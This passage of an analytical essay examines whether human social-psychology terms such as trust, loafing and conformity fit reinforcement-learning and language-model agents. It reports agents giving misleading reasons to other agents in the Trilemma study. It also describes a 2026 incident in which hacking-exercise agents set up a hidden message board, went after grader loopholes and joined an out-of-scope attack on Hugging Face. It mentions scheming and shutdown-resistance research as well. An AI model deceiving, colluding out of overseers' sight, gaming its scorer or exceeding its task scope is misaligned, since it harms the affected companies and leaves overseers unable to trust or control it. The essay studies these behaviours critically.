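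*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a reward for agents that have to cover a set of landmarks. The team's score is the negative sum of the distances from each landmark to the nearest agent. Suppose agent A is 1 step from the first landmark and 6 from the second, while agent B is 5 steps from the first and 2 from the second. Together they score −(1 + 2) = −3. Without A, the score would be −(5 + 2) = −7, so A's contribution is 4. A third agent standing far away contributes 0, and it can raise its reward only by moving closer to a landmark than both A and B are.

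People work harder when others can identify their output because they expect credit or blame for it. A difference reward, by contrast, helps an agent learn which of its actions improved the result, even if its teammates never see the reward. It also does not measure effort. If two agents cover the same landmark equally well, each gets a difference reward of 0 because the team would lose nothing without one of them. A human supervisor would probably give both some credit.

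A remedy that works for both is therefore weak evidence that they have the same cause. Other changes should affect them differently:

| Change | A person who loafs | A lazy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Let the member work alone, without further practice | Makes a full effort at once | Stays inactive or performs badly |
| Show everyone's output to the team, but reward only the team's result | Makes more effort | Changes little, unless the information improves its estimates |
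| Reward individual output without announcing it | Changes little until the person notices | Becomes more active as it learns |

In Latane and colleagues' experiment, the students who shouted less in groups shouted loudly when alone, so they were able to do the task all along. A researcher could test the same thing in agents by removing the active teammate and freezing the lazy agent's policy so that it can't learn anything new. If the lazy agent immediately did the job well, it already had the skill, and the football explanation would be wrong.

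### Idle partners among language models

Teams of language models have the same difficulty with credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that designers of such teams have to divide credit among agents as well as over time. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), some systems take up to 1,500 coordinated steps before a single reward arrives. If every message gets an equal share, the message that solved the problem gets no more credit than a routine one.

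In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair of agents in which one plans and the other carries out the reasoning. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or repeated what the planner had written. The two agents shared all their weights and differed only in their instructions, so sharing weights did not prevent laziness here, although it had in Fetch.

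Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a formula in the training method, which divides each turn's influence on learning by the number of turns in the attempt. If one attempt reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn of the short attempt counts three times as much, so the pair learns to finish in fewer turns. Early in training, attempts with an idle partner tended to be shorter. Zhang and colleagues claim that the formula also favours short attempts when both fail, but this doesn't follow, because the heavier weight should then discourage the short attempt more.

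On a test of 500 maths problems, the untrained pair solved 75.0 per cent and the trained pair 74.4 per cent, or three fewer problems. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6 per cent. Removing the division by the number of turns reduced the laziness but did not end it, so Zhang and colleagues added a reward for influence on the next step and trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work when necessary. Their full method scored 78.4 per cent.

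They measured each agent's contribution by hiding one of its steps from the model and recording how much the probabilities for the next step changed. This can miss useful work, because a partner that approves a correct step after checking it may barely change them. A misleading suggestion can also change them a lot. Rewarding influence could therefore make an idle agent busier without making it more helpful. The score on the maths problems is better evidence that the partner had become useful.

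## Language-model agents and the dispute over human vocabulary

The idle partner that Zhang and colleagues studied was a language model, trained on human writing before it joined a team. Its training text included many accounts of people punishing free-riders, textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma, and summaries of Asch's line experiment. When such a model acts as people did in those experiments, the cause may be the same as it was in people, or it may be the model's training on text about them.

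### Behaviour learned from text

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook answer is to defect. A model that defects may have compared the payoffs, or it may have recognised the game. To find out which, a researcher can keep the familiar story and change the numbers, so that a lone defector earns 40 instead of 50 and two defectors earn 10 each instead of 25. Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does (48 against 40, and 12 against 10), so a model that still defects is probably repeating the textbook answer. The researcher can also keep the original payoffs and replace the prisoners with a story the model is unlikely to have seen.

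Language models also write about their motives, which no agent in Clean Up can do. Many produce a chain of thought, a passage of working before the answer. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to find a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", much as people find faces in clouds. Fluent language used to be good evidence of a mind because only people could answer sensibly on any subject, an ability Descartes considered the one reliable outward sign of thought. Fluent text is much weaker evidence when it comes from a program built to produce it.

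The reasons a model gives can also leave out a known cause of its behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. The hints frequently changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought mentioned them in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. A mention of fairness in an agent's chain of thought is therefore a clue to why the agent shared, but it becomes good evidence only when researchers change the supposed cause and the sharing changes too.

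Most experiments with language models in games only prompt them. The model receives the rules as text, makes a move and then receives the result as more text. Its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, stay the same throughout, so it can't learn a policy from its earnings as an agent in Harvest learns from apples. If such a model retaliates, the causes lie in its earlier training and in the text it has been given. Reinforcement learning did change the weights of Zhang and colleagues' planner and reasoner, according to the pair's results. For agents trained together like this, the explanations that apply to simpler learners, such as misdirected credit, also apply, in addition to whatever the model learned from human writing. A researcher can use the model from before the joint training as a convenient control by giving it the same prompts.

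### "Trust" after a forced betrayal

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, prompted copies of Google's Gemini Pro to play against each other. In one game, a version of what economists call a Cournot game, two buyers decide at the same time how much to buy. Each unit is worth 15 to either buyer, and the price per unit equals the total that both buy. The first buyer's payoff is therefore

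$$\pi_1 = 15x_1 - x_1(x_1 + x_2).$$

Two buyers who each maximise their own payoff end up buying 5 units each and earning 25 each. If both buy only 3.75, the price falls and each earns 28.1. But if one buys 3.75, the other does best by buying 5.625, which earns it 31.6 and leaves the first with 21.1, so the game is a social dilemma.

Both agents began by buying 5 units. Agent 1 cut its purchase to 4, its opponent followed, and by round 5 both were buying 3.75. In round 6 the researchers made the opponent buy 5.625, and Agent 1 bought 5. They then cut the opponent's purchase to 2.5, and Agent 1 returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues interpret this as a betrayal that destroyed trust, followed by retaliation, an apology and forgiveness.

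To put numbers on this, they assume that the agent maximises

$$V_1 = \pi_1 + \theta\,\pi_2 - \frac{\gamma}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

They call θ, the weight on the other's payoff, trust, and they call γ, the weight on the difference between the two quantities, inequity aversion. At the quantity that maximises $V_1$, a small change in $x_1$ makes no difference, so

$$15 - 2x_1 - x_2 - \theta x_2 - \gamma(x_1 - x_2) = 0.$$

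Yao and colleagues put each round's moves into this equation to find θ and γ, but each pair of moves gives only one equation for the two unknowns. For round 6, the equation reduces to γ = 1 + 9θ, which has infinitely many solutions. They obtained γ = 1 by assuming that θ had fallen to zero, so the collapse of trust in that round was assumed rather than measured.

The first three rows of the table fit Agent 1's purchase of 5 units equally well. The last column shows what each would predict if the opponent were about to buy 3 units.

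| Description of the agent | θ | γ | Reply to 5.625 | Reply to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for the other, some dislike of unequal quantities | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Full concern for the other, strong dislike of unequal quantities | 1 | 10 | 5 | 3.25 |
| Slight spite, no dislike of unequal quantities | −0.11 | 0 | 5 | 6.17 |
| Pure self-interest | 0 | 0 | 4.69 | 6 |

A second observation would tell them apart. The researcher could copy the session just after the betrayal, tell each copy that the opponent's next purchase has been drawn at random, and announce a different quantity to each. One ambiguity would remain even then. An agent with θ = 0 and γ = 1 buys 5 units whatever the opponent does, but both agents also started at 5, so Agent 1 may simply have returned to its opening move when cooperation failed. Its purchase was also close to the purely self-interested choice of 4.69 units,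 and buying 5 instead lowered its score by only 0.1 points out of 22.

For the next round, Yao and colleagues report θ = 1 and γ = 0, and conclude that the punishment mechanism had switched off. But these values do not solve their equation at the stated quantities, 3.75 and 2.5, because the left side equals 2.5 instead of zero. If θ was 1, γ must have been 2, so the supposed aversion had doubled.

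They also propose a rule for how trust changes from round to round. The rule multiplies three factors, one of which is the share of rounds remaining. When the agents can observe each other, none of the factors is above 1, so in a ten-round game the rule can't give more than 0.6 for round 5 or more than 0.2 for round 9. But the values they extracted from the moves were higher, at 1.0 and 0.6.

The last round is more informative, because an agent made the exact best reply to its opponent's previous purchase. If neither weight can be negative, both must be zero. Yao and colleagues conclude that altruism fades as the end approaches, but someone who cares about another player's payoff has as much reason to care in the last round as in the first. The agents behaved more like a selfish player who cooperates for the sake of later rounds and has no reason to continue once there are none.

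The names of the parameters are also misleading. Trust usually means an expectation about what someone will do, but θ is the weight on another's payoff, which psychologists would call social value orientation (θ = 1 corresponds to an angle of 45°). γ compares the quantities the agents buy, not their payoffs. If one buyer valued the goods more highly, equal quantities would produce unequal payoffs.

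The prompt may explain much of the cooperation in the other game, in which agents bid for shares of a resource. Its instructions were to establish "a low-bid cooperation state", match low bids and punish exploitation. When one agent later explained why its profit had risen, it cited the "Key Insight" from the prompt. Agents told to maximise only their payoff for the current round played selfishly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the prompt, but suggest that a notion of fairness is built into the models, because agents in larger groups acted erratically when they saw only the group's total. A simpler explanation is that each agent's cooperative quantity in the buying game is 7.5 divided by the number of buyers, and an agent that doesn't know that number can't calculate the quantity.

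### Five copies with conflicting instructions

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) gave groups of models no payoffs. Five copies of one model acted as assistants to the employees of an imaginary company and had to divide up its work. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had told friends in private that they would not work with Bob, a colleague who had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. The agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons, but the instructions forbade agents to reveal what their employees had said in private. An agent could therefore mislead the others, break a confidence, refuse to explain itself or give way.

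Across seven open-weight models, 135 of the 140 agents that represented Alice or Carol tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 107 gave a false or misleading reason. Most runs ended without a valid division of the work because neither agent gave way. When Taraz and colleagues removed the confidentiality instruction, 71 per cent of agents disclosed the real reason, compared with 29 per cent under the ordinary instruction and 1 per cent under a stronger one.

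A control condition in a separate experiment shows that the misleading reasons served a purpose. Alice's agent could use another colleague's meeting request as an excuse to miss a meeting with Bob. When the employee did not want to avoid Bob, agents treated the same request as optional and did not cite it.

Taraz and colleagues define deception by behaviour, so an agent deceives if it systematically tries to make another believe something false, whatever its intentions. They similarly caution that the "cooperative gestures" some agents made, such as declining to push the other employee towards Bob, may be strategic. Researchers could test this by guaranteeing an agent's employee the preferred task before the discussion begins. Gestures made only to win the task should then stop.

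This experiment casts doubt on a general tendency to cooperate. Although the agents were copies of the same model, they competed because they acted for different people. But the stubborn agents were also loyal to employees who had good reason to avoid Bob, so whether they count as cooperative depends on whom they are supposed to cooperate with.

### The message board of July 2026

The largest known case of cooperation among language-model agents occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,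 reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within six days. The agents called one another "peers" and the whole group a "collective".

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, so they looked for a general method of getting a passing score without solving them. An AI model classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It found that 97 were seeking information about how their work would be scored, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and only 21 mentioned helping peers or the collective.

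These figures are good evidence that the agents had similar goals, but weak evidence that they had a joint one. Commuters running for the same train have the same goal without having a joint one. Stronger evidence comes from agents that ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts and would inform only the others. However, several of these agents wrote that their chances were already poor, so they had little to lose. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed to end its run after others pressed it, reasoning that its utility was "maybe already near zero". By contrast, the agent that had first suggested one kind of experiment cancelled its own version shortly before finishing, because the risk to its task seemed too high. In these few cases, at least, agents' willingness to help seems to have depended on how much they had to lose.

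The help may also have come from earlier training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover the effect of this training. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the agents had a shared intention.

### Copying, conformity or the same model

The records contain clear cases of imitation. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first. Some eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within minutes an agent looked at it, wrote that it would use the new convention and made its own. The last agent copied the idea, but the second probably came up with it independently. An observer who only counted the mailboxes might have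 concluded that every agent after the first was an imitator.

Reinvention is unsurprising because about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Like agents that share one policy, they will often respond alike to the same situation without influencing each other. This affects how to read the most striking figure in the report. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. If 533 people had done so, we would suspect strong social pressure. But copies of a model do not make independent decisions. If the decisions of any two copies correlated at only .1, all 533 would carry about as much information as

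$$\frac{533}{1 + 532 \times 0.1} \approx 10$$

independent ones.

Some agents seem to have taken account of what others did. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, partly because of "peers doing it". The others' activity may have suggested that the attack was useful, which would be informational influence, or made it seem acceptable, which would be closer to conformity, but one sentence isn't enough to tell which. Participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after an agent showed that an attack could work. This timing fits informational influence, but agents could also have responded to the opportunity itself.

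The agents also had conventions for asking others to wait or stop. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to request access and asked the group for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan even though the objector had no evident way to penalise it. This resembles norm-following more closely than anything Köster and colleagues found in their berry-eating agents. But the first agent had already questioned whether the email was appropriate, so it may have needed little persuading. Another agent complied with a request to wait even though it noticed that many others were ignoring the request. By Bicchieri's definition, this looks more like obeying a rule than following a social norm, because the agent's compliance did not depend on what the others did.

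A researcher could separate these explanations by saving an agent's record from just before it joined the attack and continuing it many times in a sealed simulation with an invented target. The researcher would vary the number of other participants and the attack's reported success independently.

- If copies join as often when no one else takes part, the 90 per cent reflects what this model does in this situation.
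- If joining rises with reported success but not with the number of participants, the agents are using others as a source of information.
- If it rises with the number of participants even when all of them report failure, the agents are conforming.

The investigators could not run such a test on the model mainly responsible, because they had no means of querying it.

Wijk and colleagues also warn about how they obtained their evidence. The transcripts were so long that they left most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers did not have time to check the 100 classifications closely. Our knowledge of the agents' motives therefore comes largely from one model's summary of reasons that another model had written down.

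### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, believe researchers have misread such evidence before. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers taught sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". The researchers recorded impressive moments like this without counting the unimpressive ones or asking how often such a combination would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest sentence, of 16 signs, was a repetitive request for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs.

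Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals that people did not intend. They criticise it for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and using words such as "pretending" that the results do not support. Their paper is not about cooperation, but the criticisms also apply to research on that subject. Yao and colleagues report trust values for only one sequence of moves and give no measure of how much the values vary between games. Their prompt for the bidding game also openly cued the agents, as Nim's trainers had accidentally cued him.

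One of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues propose would be useful in almost any study of this kind. When a model is told both to finish its work and to shut down, and it wavers, researchers may describe this as resisting shutdown. The control is to give the model an equally contradictory but harmless task, such as recommending one dessert after learning that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, its behavior seemed alarming only because the scenario involved shutdown.

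They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's desires. The actor's behaviour in the role does not predict their behaviour elsewhere. The comparison fits experiments with invented companies, including that of Taraz and colleagues, better than the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents entered a real company's systems. But those agents had started from a hacking exercise, so their behaviour may be weak evidence of how agents act on ordinary tasks.

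In 2019 the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina had asked AI researchers more generally, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, to apply rich psychological terms with care. A term such as "theory of mind" has a history in research on people and animals, so readers will assume more from it than a test score supports. Critics need to take similar care with the word "anthropomorphism". In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) examined 22 ethically oriented studies of chatbots. Most of the studies defined anthropomorphism as ascribing human qualities to something non-human, but they measured it in very different ways.

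### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known defence of human vocabulary. He argued that the most effective way to predict the behaviour of some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program does better to assume that it wants to win than to study its code. On this view, the predictions that "wants" makes possible justify using the word, whatever goes on inside the program.

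The Hugging Face incident is an unusually good example for this defence. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have earned them a passing score. But their written reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and many spent days looking for ways round this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, it did not exist. An observer who knew only how OpenAI scored the tasks would have expected the agents to submit their answers and stop, so attributing a false belief about the scoring to them gave a better prediction of what they did.

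But Dennett's standard justifies each term separately. Some agents wrote things like "OH MY GOD!" when they discovered the message board. Calling them excited predicts no more than saying they had found something useful, unless excitement has further effects, such as making them careless. The parameter that Yao and colleagues call trust is even harder to justify, because they calculate it after each move from that same move, and with two adjustable weights they can fit almost any quantity. To meet Dennett's standard, they would have to fix both weights using some rounds and predict the agent's purchases in others.

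Prediction is also a weaker standard than explanation. The intentional stance could justify saying that an agent acts as if it wanted revenge, which is useful to anyone who has to deal with it, but it would not support the claim that retaliation has the same cause in the agent as in people. Summerfield and colleagues accept that some researchers may reasonably adopt a functional view of mental terms, but they object that many studies lack the results to support it, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

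### Denying a real similarity

Frans de Waal, who ran the experiment with cucumbers and grapes, worried about the opposite mistake. He coined "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance the idea that humans and animals share a characteristic, and he thought scientists were too ready to count this as caution. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, common descent makes a common cause likely, so anyone who claims the causes differ also needs evidence.

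That argument doesn't apply to Q-learners, which share no ancestors with people and have learned nothing from them. Denying that Banchio and Mantegazza's memoryless agents forgive each other isn't anthropodenial, because those agents have no way to record an offence. Language models are a harder case. They share no ancestors with us either, but they were trained to predict what people write, which depends on what people believe and want. A network could learn to do this by memorising common phrases or by developing something that works like beliefs and wants. It may do the first for some psychological terms and the second for others.

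Summerfield and colleagues appeal to parsimony, the principle that we should prefer simple causes to complex mental ones when both explain the behaviour. This is easy to apply to the chimpanzee Nim, whose signs fit the hypothesis that he kept signing until the orange arrived. It is less useful for agents that divided up work, kept track of who was responsible for what and adopted signatures to prevent impersonation. Saying that these agents were continuing text doesn't explain why they did these things and not others, because it is true of everything a language model does.

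Refusing to apply human concepts to models can also cause practical problems. If models do conform, a safety test on one isolated agent will underestimate what a thousand connected agents may do. An investigator who refused on principle to consider conformity would not think of varying the number of participants. Freire and colleagues also raise the possibility of perceiving social capacities that are real but not human, which other researchers call "sociomorphing". Explaining the behavior of a group of near-identical agents that can copy one another's work within minutes may require concepts that human psychology lacks.

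### Predictions that would favour each side

People who use a human term for agents' behavior and people who object to it often agree on what the agents did, but they should disagree about what the agents would do in untested circumstances.

| Test | Favours the human term | Favours a narrower description |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incentives and change the story | Behaviour changes about as much as people's does | Behaviour follows the story and ignores the incentives |
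| Remove the reason the agent gives, and nothing else | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues |
| Measure the trait in one task and predict behaviour in an unrelated one | The prediction succeeds | The prediction fails, or the prompt alone predicts as well |
| Run a new experiment on people and models before publishing either result | The models show the same pattern, including the mistakes | The models reproduce older textbook results, or show no clear pattern |

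The first test needs a human comparison because stories influence people too. People cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when the experimenter calls it the Community Game rather than the Wall Street Game. A model would therefore not be less humanlike just because its behaviour changed with the name, unless it also stopped responding to the payoffs.

The second test could settle part of the argument about the Hugging Face attack. Most agents gave the scoring as a reason for joining. In a simulated version, the researcher could tell some of them, truthfully and from a source they accept, that the scorer checks only the answer. If those agents then submitted their answers and ignored the attack, the scoring would be the reason that mattered. If they joined anyway, the researcher should look at the other participants, the agents' training in collaboration, or the mere opportunity to join.

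The fourth test is the most demanding for language models because it rules out recall. A model could learn the results of Asch's experiment from thousands of sources, including the finding that people conform far less when one other person dissents. If a model behaved the same way, that would show only that it fits the published pattern. In an experiment too new to appear in any training text, the researcher would have to use the concept of conformity alone to predict how people and models will respond. An opponent who thinks the models are reciting should make a competing prediction from the published literature before the data come in.
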